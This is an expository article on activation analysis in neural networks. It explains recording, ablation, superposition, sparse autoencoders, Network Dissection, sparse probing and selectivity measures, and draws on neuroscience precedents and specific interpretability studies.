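# Activation analysis: what the components of a neural network respond to, and what happens when they are removed

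## Components, activations and ablation

Activation analysis is a set of methods for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers that its internal components produce, and infer from them what each component responds to. The rest of the network may not use a component's response, so researchers also remove components, which is called ablation, and see how the output changes.

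Activation analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding how a network reaches its decisions, which is that people's knowledge of the mechanism lets them predict the network's behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The field exists because developers don't write these mechanisms by hand. They design a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs are good, so when training stops they don't yet know what any single part does.

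### Layers of units

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a = f(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights, b the constant and f the fixed function. The next layer takes these activations as input, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each kind of object or a probability for each possible next word.

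Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Applying a set of weights this way produces a grid of numbers called a map, and the unit in these networks is the channel that the map belongs to. If a channel's weights match vertical edges, its map has high values wherever the picture contains a vertical edge. To compare pictures, researchers often reduce the map to its maximum or average, which discards the location of the response.

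Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Each block expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies the fixed function, and projects the result back to the original size. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, read before the projection. MLP stands for "multilayer perceptron", an older name for this kind of block.

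Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the head adds up information from those positions in those proportions. A researcher can record both a head's attention pattern, which is the table of weights, and its output, which is the vector it contributes at each position. The pattern shows where the information came from but not what it was. Sharkey and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention patterns can often mislead researchers.

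### The activation matrix

Suppose a researcher runs N inputs through a network and records M units. The recordings fill a table with N rows and M columns, the activation matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the activation of unit j on input i. Here is an invented one for three channels of an image classifier, with each map reduced to its maximum:

| Input | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
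|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Dog on a sofa | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cow on grass | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Grey car on a road | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

A row shows how the network represents one input. If two inputs have similar rows, these units represent them similarly, even if they look different to a person. A column shows what one unit responds to, and sorting it from high to low puts the unit's top-activating examples first. Channel 1 is selective for dogs in this small set. Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one kind of input than to others, and researchers use several formulas to measure it.

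Channel 3 is harder to interpret because its column fits "grass" and "green" equally well. Only another row, such as one for a green car, could separate the two. A column supports conclusions only about the inputs in the table. For a language model, each row is usually a token in its context rather than a whole text, so a thousand-token document supplies a thousand rows.

### Origins in neuroscience

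Neuroscientists were recording such columns one cell at a time in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, placed fine electrodes in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats and projected spots and slits of light onto their retinas. They recorded several hundred cells and based their findings on 45 that they observed for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit and not at all to a horizontal one. As they rotated the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and quickly rose to a maximum. This sequence of responses is an early tuning curve, which shows how a unit's activation changes as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus in steps.

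Hubel and Wiesel could also explain the preference. Light excited the cell in a central strip and inhibited it in the regions on either side. A vertical slit covered only the strip, while a horizontal slit crossed into the inhibitory regions. A large spot covering the strip and both regions had no effect. The choice of stimulus mattered a great deal, since earlier recordings from single cells in this part of the cat's brain had concentrated on responses to diffuse light and had revealed little about what the visual cortex did (Wurtz, 2009, *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*).

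Nearly half a century later, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported cells that responded to far more abstract properties. The subjects were eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The team recorded 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, some of them single neurons and some small groups that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit, tested with 87 pictures, fired to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

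Such units are now called concept cells, though definitions vary. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reserves the term for units that respond to exactly one picture and to the matching written name. Of its 314 selective units, 86 met this definition. The paper notes that a silent unit might also have qualified if the experimenters had shown its preferred concept. As in the grass-or-green problem, the limited set of stimuli restricts what can be concluded about a unit.

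These results do not establish the popular reading of one neuron for one person, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves rejected. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects. They also argued that finding a picture that activated a cell in so short a session suggests that each cell responds to other pictures they didn't test. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow.

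Ablation descends from the study of brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces the approach from Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century to the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Unlike a recording, a deficit that follows damage is evidence about cause. However, earlier strokes or impairments may contribute to the deficit, or it might reflect general damage. Researchers therefore look for a dissociation, which *Methods matter* defines as a lesion that impairs one function and spares another. A double dissociation, in which a lesion elsewhere does the reverse, is stronger evidence.

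Recordings and lesions can suggest different roles for the same tissue. The cells that fired to Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry are in the medial temporal lobe. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive images, and suggest that the cells serve memory instead. From the recordings alone, it would be natural to conclude that people need these cells to recognise a face.

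### Removing and restoring a unit exactly

Artificial networks avoid most of the practical obstacles to recording from brains. A researcher can record every unit on as many inputs as the computing budget allows, whereas the cat experiments needed hours for each cell and the hospital recordings covered only what the clinically placed electrodes could reach. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems.

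The removal is also precise. To ablate a unit, the researcher runs the network, overwrites the unit's activation with a fixed value, and lets the later layers compute from the altered value. The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's average activation, and the choice can change the result. Each neuron j in an MLP block has an activation a_j and a fixed output vector v_j, and the block's output is the sum of the products a_j v_j, plus a constant. Overwriting a_j with a value c therefore changes the block's output by (c − a_j) v_j and alters nothing else at that point. The weights stay the same, so running the network again without the overwriting step undoes the ablation, whereas the surgical removal of a hippocampus is permanent.

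If removing a unit changes the output substantially, the unit is necessary for that output, at least on the inputs tested. Lesion studies have mostly tested for necessity in this way, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes a tradition of disturbing one element at a time. This approach can miss the importance of two units that carry the same information, because removing either one alone may have no effect even though removing both would make the network fail. To test whether a group of units is sufficient, the researcher keeps that group, removes the others in some stated set, and checks whether the output stays largely the same.

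Each ablation requires its own run of the network, so ablating hundreds of thousands of units one by one takes a lot of computation. In such cases, researchers often use an attribution score instead, which estimates a unit's effect without removing it. They calculate the score from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in each activation.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

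All this assumes that single units are sensible things to study. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report polysemanticity in attention heads too, and conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. Researchers are again disputing how common polysemantic neurons are.

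The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains grass".

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Let feature A have the activation pattern (1, 0), feature B the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C the pattern (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows in a plane, the patterns are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adding the products. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C each give −0.5, so a function that turns negative numbers into zero recovers the right answer. If A and B are present, the two correct checks give only 0.5 each. If all three are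 present, the patterns cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. The first neuron responds positively to A and negatively to B and C, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who recorded it alone.

If superposition is right, researchers should look for directions (particular combinations of activations) instead of single neurons. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the first one's activations. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry corresponds to one direction, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers can record and ablate these features much as they do neurons.

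An autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations imperfectly, whereas neurons have the advantage of being part of the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 that used an autoencoder with 16 million features. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Responding and mattering

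Sharkey and colleagues observe that a description of a component can cover what causes it to activate or what follows from its activation, and should preferably cover both. In the notation above, what a neuron responds to depends on how a_j varies with the input. Whether the neuron matters depends on v_j and on what the later layers do with it. A neuron can respond to a feature and have no effect on a given output, or the reverse. The four examples, all invented, use one feature, French text, and one output, a language model's continuation of a French sentence.

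| Does the unit respond to French? | Does the continuation depend on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A neuron is highly active on French and nearly silent elsewhere. After its ablation the model slips into English halfway through the sentence. |
| Yes | No | A neuron has the same activations, but several others carry the same information. After its ablation the model continues in French as before. |
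| No | Yes | A neuron is active, in every language, on words that span several tokens. After its ablation the model garbles long words, French ones included. |
| No | No | A neuron is active on the digits of telephone numbers. Its ablation leaves French prose as it was. |

Searching the activation matrix for French-sensitive units would find both the neuron that the model relies on and the redundant one, but would not show which is which. Ablating a neuron may have little effect because the neuron is redundant, or because later components change their output to make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Someone who ablated each neuron in turn but scored only the French continuations would pick out the long-word neuron, and might well call it a French neuron.

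That mistake has a real counterpart in hardware. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports removing single transistors from a processor and checking whether it could still boot each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing any one of a further group stopped only one game, which could suggest that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The paper calls this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. The game did depend on those transistors, but the experiment did not justify naming them after it. The same caution applies to the long-word neuron, because a test on German and English would show that the damage is not specific to French.

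The yes-or-no answers in the table also leave out differences of degree. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had to set a threshold before they could count responsive cells (five standard deviations above the average baseline, and at least two spikes). A study of an artificial network needs two thresholds, one for the response and one for the change in output.

Even if a neuron meets both criteria, its response may not be the reason it matters. Suppose it is somewhat active on all text and more active on French, but later layers need only the baseline activation. Setting the neuron to zero would then damage the model's performance on all text, including French, but losing the extra activation on French would not contribute to the damage.

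## Recording responses to natural inputs

To find out what a unit responds to, most researchers begin with natural inputs, which are photographs and texts that nobody made for the experiment. Every step of this short procedure involves a choice that limits what the recordings can show.

### From choosing a unit to reading its examples

The researcher first decides which numbers to record. Researchers usually record MLP neurons immediately after the fixed function. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that this function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself. This reason for looking at one coordinate at a time doesn't apply to the vector that runs through the whole model, to which every block adds its output.

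Many recent models have gated blocks. A gated block computes two numbers for each neuron, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. In these blocks, a neuron's activation is defined as this product, which can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

There is no standard dataset for recording responses, and *FADE* (2025) notes that studies differ in both the dataset and the number of samples they use to describe a unit. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) used over five million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, mathematics problems and code for most of its measurements. Running the data through the network is relatively easy because it requires no training. Voita and colleagues recorded the responses of a model with 66 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a single graphics processor by loading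 one layer at a time.

Storing the activations is harder. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000 MLP neurons, so five million tokens would produce 2.6 trillion activations, or more than five terabytes at two bytes each. Researchers therefore often save a summary. Voita and colleagues kept only whether each neuron was active. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes averaging the absolute value of each activation over all the tokens in a prompt, a compromise it attributes to limited memory. The average does not show which word caused a response, or whether the response was positive or negative.

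Finally, the researcher reads the top-activating examples, each with its surrounding text or, for an image channel, with the active part of the picture highlighted. A more careful researcher also divides the range of activations into bands, draws a few examples from each, and notes how many inputs each band contains. The researcher can form a hypothesis from these examples, but then needs to test it on other inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes this test an explicit third stage for image classifiers, after selecting images with high activation and generating candidate concepts from them.

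### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of reading examples. They merged five collections of labelled pictures into one dataset, Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies.

For each channel k, the method gathers the activations at every position in every picture and finds the threshold T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the value reaches T. These pixels form the channel's active region, M. If L is the region that people labelled with concept c, the overlap score is

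IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M or L or both).

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The totals include all pictures that have labels of the concept's type. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the highest-scoring one becomes the channel's label.

Suppose a channel's active region covers 10,000 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 20,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 27,000 pixels, and the score is 3,000 / 27,000 = 0.11. This is well above the minimum for counting the channel as a dog detector, although 70% of its active region lies outside dogs and it misses 85% of the dog pixels. If both regions covered 10,000 pixels, they would need to share only 770 to reach the minimum score of 0.04.

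The fixed threshold also limits the scores of concepts that cover much of the image. If a channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels and sky covers 10% of the image, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel is sky. Bau and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the scores are safer for comparing networks than for describing a channel.

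Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 highlighted pictures for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among the channels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few colour and texture concepts to match what those channels responded to. A channel that responds consistently to something missing from Broden still gets a low score.

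The most informative experiment by Bau and colleagues tested an earlier paper's claim that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable as single units. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The replacement was a rotation, which loses no information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training had evidently aligned recognisable concepts with individual channels.

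Channels could still be harder to interpret than directions that researchers find deliberately. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found neurons whose four top-activating pictures had unrelated content, and found sparse autoencoder features substantially more interpretable. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged interpretability by scoring generated pictures. The two results are compatible, since a neuron can be easier to interpret than a random mixture but harder than a learned direction.

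Later versions of the method remove some of its restrictions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does not require a fixed list of concepts, combines several concepts in one explanation, and can explain a chosen range of activations instead of only the highest. It also displays pictures that activate the neuron but do not match part of the explanation, so a reader can see what the label leaves out.

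### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons

Some labels for text need no annotation, because every token has a known identity and position. Voita and colleagues based their classification of neurons on these two properties. They studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's fixed function turns negative sums into zero, so a neuron counts as active when its output is above zero.

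Voita and colleagues found that many neurons were never active on a collection of more than 20 million tokens, and called these neurons dead. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection.

Other neurons in the first half detected n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of single tokens if it was active at least 95% of the time that each of its tokens (five at most) appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Meeting both requirements is much harder than having a word that recurs among the top examples. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons passed. Most of them detected variants of one word, such as "weather"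 with and without a capital letter. Together, the neurons that passed covered more than 10,000 tokens, though those in any one layer covered no more than about 1,500.

Voita and colleagues then compared each detector's output vector with the vocabulary. The "weather" neuron's vector promotes likely next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from their own triggers. Voita and colleagues inferred these effects from the weights and did not remove the neurons to confirm them.

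For position, they measured how much knowing a token's place in the text tells a researcher about whether the neuron is active. If a neuron is active a fraction f of the time overall and a fraction f_p of the time at position p, and there are T positions, the mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ].

A neuron that is equally active everywhere scores zero, and one that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The cut-off for a positional neuron was 0.05. A neuron active 34% of the time in one half and 66% in the other would reach it, so the category includes neurons whose activity still depends heavily on the words. By contrast, ten neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model were active only in certain bands of positions, whatever the text,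 and together their bands covered every position. The larger models had no neurons with repeating bands like these.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to current models. Even within OPT, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It normalises after each block, while the other models normalise before. Counting a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero is a bigger problem. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examined models with smooth activation functions, including Llama and Pythia, and found a group of neurons whose distinctive structure lies mostly in the negative part of their range, which an on-or-off record discards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The positive and negative activations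 of such a neuron need separate lists of examples. Some researchers still use the zero threshold for gated models. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), for instance, counts how often each neuron's activation is positive.

Layers in newer models may be less silent. The exploratory post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that MLP neurons in Google's Gemma-2-2B exceeded a threshold on 10–25% of tokens. This result covers only one model, and the percentage depends on the threshold.

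The evidence on position is indirect. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each layer relied on words at different positions and found almost identical profiles for eight natural texts and a scrambled one (correlations above 0.99). This fits the idea that models process position partly separately from content, but a layer's profile doesn't show whether any single neuron is positional. Some early-layer neurons can't be explained by a token or a position alone. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, identified first-layer neurons whose activations depend on properties of the surrounding text. His method combines the model's weights with a calibration text and can find neurons that were never active on that text, which recording alone cannot do.

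### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for neurons whose activations predict it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property of the input from the network's activations. It might compute w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b and classify the text as French if the total is positive. Gurnee and colleagues allowed the probe to use at most k neurons and measured how accuracy changed as k fell. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

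Choosing the neurons is difficult because even a layer of only 1,000 neurons has over eight trillion possible groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best group among these neurons. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

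"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the probes on held-out data. It interpreted the results using precision, the share of a probe's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that the probe finds. If a single-neuron probe for French has high recall and low precision, the neuron may respond to something broader than French, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

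Many neurons in the early layers seemed to detect compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded them on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. As superposition predicts, adding the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" from every other combination of tokens observed, because the unrelated phrases that activated one neuron mostly did not activate the others.

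The middle layers had much cleaner neurons for context. One was active on French text, and another responded to the keyword "return" only in Go code. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons had only one meaning, but stressed that this would be hard to prove, because a rare second meaning would rarely show up in a random sample.

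A probe can also score well because its dataset is easy. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen non-title tokens to lower the score. The number of neurons a probe uses, k, is also hard to interpret. If three neurons together predict "living female footballer" and no single neuron does, the feature might be in superposition, or the model might have one neuron for each part of the description.

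Later researchers also found neurons selective for a language, usually with a different statistic. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes the method, which records how often a neuron is active in each language, scales the frequencies to sum to one, and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages has an entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.79 for one equally active in all six. The method filters out neurons with weak activity, then selects the 1–5% with the lowest entropy. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages in two Llama-based models, where a selected neuron had to be active more than about half the time in at least one language. These results extend the finding to gated models. They don't measure how common such neurons are, because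 selecting a fixed percentage returns candidates from almost any network.

Sparse probing is now used to test sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses 35 classification tasks and limits the probe to the one, two or five most relevant features. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that in many settings where autoencoder features had seemed to improve probes, the benefit disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines.

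### Top examples and the rest of the range

Top-activating examples can be misleading, as they were for one of the compound-word neurons. In 300 million tokens of text, this neuron responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when the search covered 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the letters "he" inside German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 would have called it a neuron for a fragment of German. Searching more text makes the problem worse, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a rare input that produces an extreme response.

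A neuron's lower activations can have a different meaning from its highest ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) recorded neurons on inputs from several concepts and found that each concept's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped cluster with its own average. A neuron's activation level could therefore indicate which of several concepts was present, and looking only at its highest activations would reveal just one of them.

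One remedy that takes little compute is to calculate a neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. Most responded to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Averages can miss a strong response to a token in one rare context, because most of the token's uses are in other contexts.

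Checking an explanation over the whole range of activations is more thorough but costs more, because people would have to judge a very large number of inputs, most of which don't activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used importance sampling for image neurons, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the uneven selection. This cut the number of labels needed about thirtyfold, and a better way of combining the raters' answers cut it by another factor of five. The estimated cost of the study fell from $108,000 to $720.

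### One neuron, several datasets

Sampling the whole range doesn't help if the dataset is too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this when they tried to confirm their own interpretations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

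To measure how general the problem was, they collected 624,712 sentences in four datasets: one from Quora, two from Wikipedia, and one from online novels. They recorded BERT's final-layer vector at the marker that opens each sentence and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons and 14% of the 29 random sets. This suggests that the patterns within a dataset were real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

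Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested 33 random directions, and both annotators found a pattern for 82% of them. Neurons had no advantage over random directions, unlike in the rotation experiment on AlexNet. This is likely because the neurons tested were coordinates of the model's running vector, where no fixed function acts on each coordinate separately. The result therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally arbitrary, though the German fragments show that they can be misleading in a similar way.

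The way BERT arranges sentences explains most of this. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and the four datasets occupy such different regions that a simple classifier could tell them apart. The top ten sentences in any direction often come from one cluster, and an annotator sees what that cluster has in common. These shared features differ between datasets and may have nothing to do with the direction itself. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns.

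Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common tokens appeared as a neuron's activation increased. For 0.8% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more frequent in all four datasets, and for another 0.8% it became steadily rarer. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall, so most of these relationships did not hold across all four.

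They recommended testing interpretations on several datasets, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats this advice. A description based on a neuron's responses to Quora text should predict which Wikipedia sentences activate it before anyone looks at them. Gurnee and colleagues add the useful variation of reading a suspected French neuron's top examples in collections that should contain hardly any French. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, argues that an explanation should also predict behaviour when the proposed mechanism is kept but the properties that usually accompany it are not. Natural text rarely separates these properties cleanly from the mechanism, so this test usually needs inputs that the experimenter designs.

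## Measuring selectivity with controlled inputs

In natural data, features often occur together. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of the pictures that activated it most strongly showed clocks, but further experiments suggested that it responds to curves, which clocks contain. Strong responses to more photographs of clocks would fit either explanation, so telling them apart requires an image with one feature and not the other, such as a drawing of a single curve on a plain background.

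Researchers design inputs that differ in one property and match in any others that could explain the response. This can be difficult because changing one property often changes another. Twenty dots usually cover more of a picture than two, so a unit that seems sensitive to number might be responding to the total dark area. An experimenter can shrink the dots as their number grows, but then dot size varies with number instead. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes a compromise used in experiments on monkeys. The experimenter makes several sets of pictures, holds different properties constant in each, and looks for units that respond to number in the same way in every set.

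### Two selectivity formulas

The class selectivity index compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its average response to all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience to test whether selective units matter more to a network, a question that also requires ablation. They calculated a unit's average activation for each class of test image, averaging over the whole map if the unit was an image channel. The index is

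selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean across the other classes. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

The index doesn't measure the size of a response. Class means of 6 and 2 give (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5, and so do means of 0.6 and 0.2. This is reasonable up to a point, since a unit with small activations can still have a large effect if its output weights are large, but a very faint response can score as high as a strong one.

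The index also gives low scores to units that carry information about several classes. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 4 for five classes and 0 for five others. The highest mean is 4, the mean of the other nine is 1.78, and the index is only 0.38, even though the unit perfectly separates the two groups of classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which gave similar results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the index with the same caveat and lists several alternatives.

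The index works only if activations can't be negative, as in the hidden layers that Morcos and colleagues studied. In a gated language model, a neuron might have means of 1 and −0.5, which would give a meaningless score of 3. The standardized difference of means avoids this problem. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* calculates it as

S = (μ_target − μ_distractor) / (σ + ε),

where the means come from prompts for the target task and from unrelated "distractor" prompts, σ is the neuron's standard deviation over all the prompts together, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because σ includes the gap between the two groups, S can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

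The four invented units below show how the formulas differ. For each unit, the two groups of inputs are the same size, and the spread is the standard deviation within each group.

| Unit | Target mean | Other mean | Spread | Index | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| D | 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.79 |

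Both formulas give A and B the same score, even though B's activations are all ten times smaller. Unit C's two groups overlap more, which lowers S but not the index. Unit D has a high baseline on all inputs, which lowers only the index.

Even a good formula for selectivity can mislead if the inputs are badly matched. For its mathematics models, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* used 800 school mathematics problems as the target and 1,600 distractor prompts, half of them questions about a passage and half everyday conversation. A neuron that responds to digits would score well on this comparison. The paper also deliberately left computer code out of the distractors because mathematics and code may use some of the same abilities. A high score could therefore reflect something the two share.

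### Tuning curves and curve detectors

Tuning curves, like the one Hubel and Wiesel recorded by rotating a slit of light, provide more detail than a single score. Cammarata and colleagues plotted tuning curves for ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to prefer curves at a different orientation. They first rotated natural images. Each neuron's activation formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill the few gaps between the bumps.

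Photographs don't come with labels for the orientation and radius of their curves, so Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves with known values of both. They recorded the response of neuron 3b:379 to each combination of orientation and radius. The most effective drawing raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii but was sensitive to orientation, and changes in colour or lighting made little difference.

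The curve neurons also responded weakly to straight edges, which raised the possibility that they detected any shape with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with drawings of angles. A neuron responded most strongly where the angle most resembled its preferred curve. Rounding the corner in steps raised the peak response each time. This graded series is better evidence than comparing curves with unrelated photographs, because neighbouring drawings differ in little except roundness.

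Cammarata and colleagues went back to natural images to look for a second function. One author sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and they then estimated how much each category contributed to the neuron's average activation. They calculated this by multiplying each activation level by how often it occurs, so that the many very weak responses did not dominate. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the average activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, since many of the images labelled as unrelated contained subtle curves. The percentage alone does not rule out a minor second function.

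Drawings can mislead too. When tested with drawings, one neuron in the following layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which would have been hard to guess from the drawings alone.

Widely spaced steps could also miss sudden jumps in a tuning curve. In InceptionV1, barely perceptible changes to the drawn curves sometimes shifted a curve neuron's activation by several standard deviations. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats each tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many dimensions, one for each way an image can vary. It reports smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the images that most excited neurons in the brain's visual areas. The jumps in InceptionV1 show that an artificial unit's landscape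 can be much rougher.

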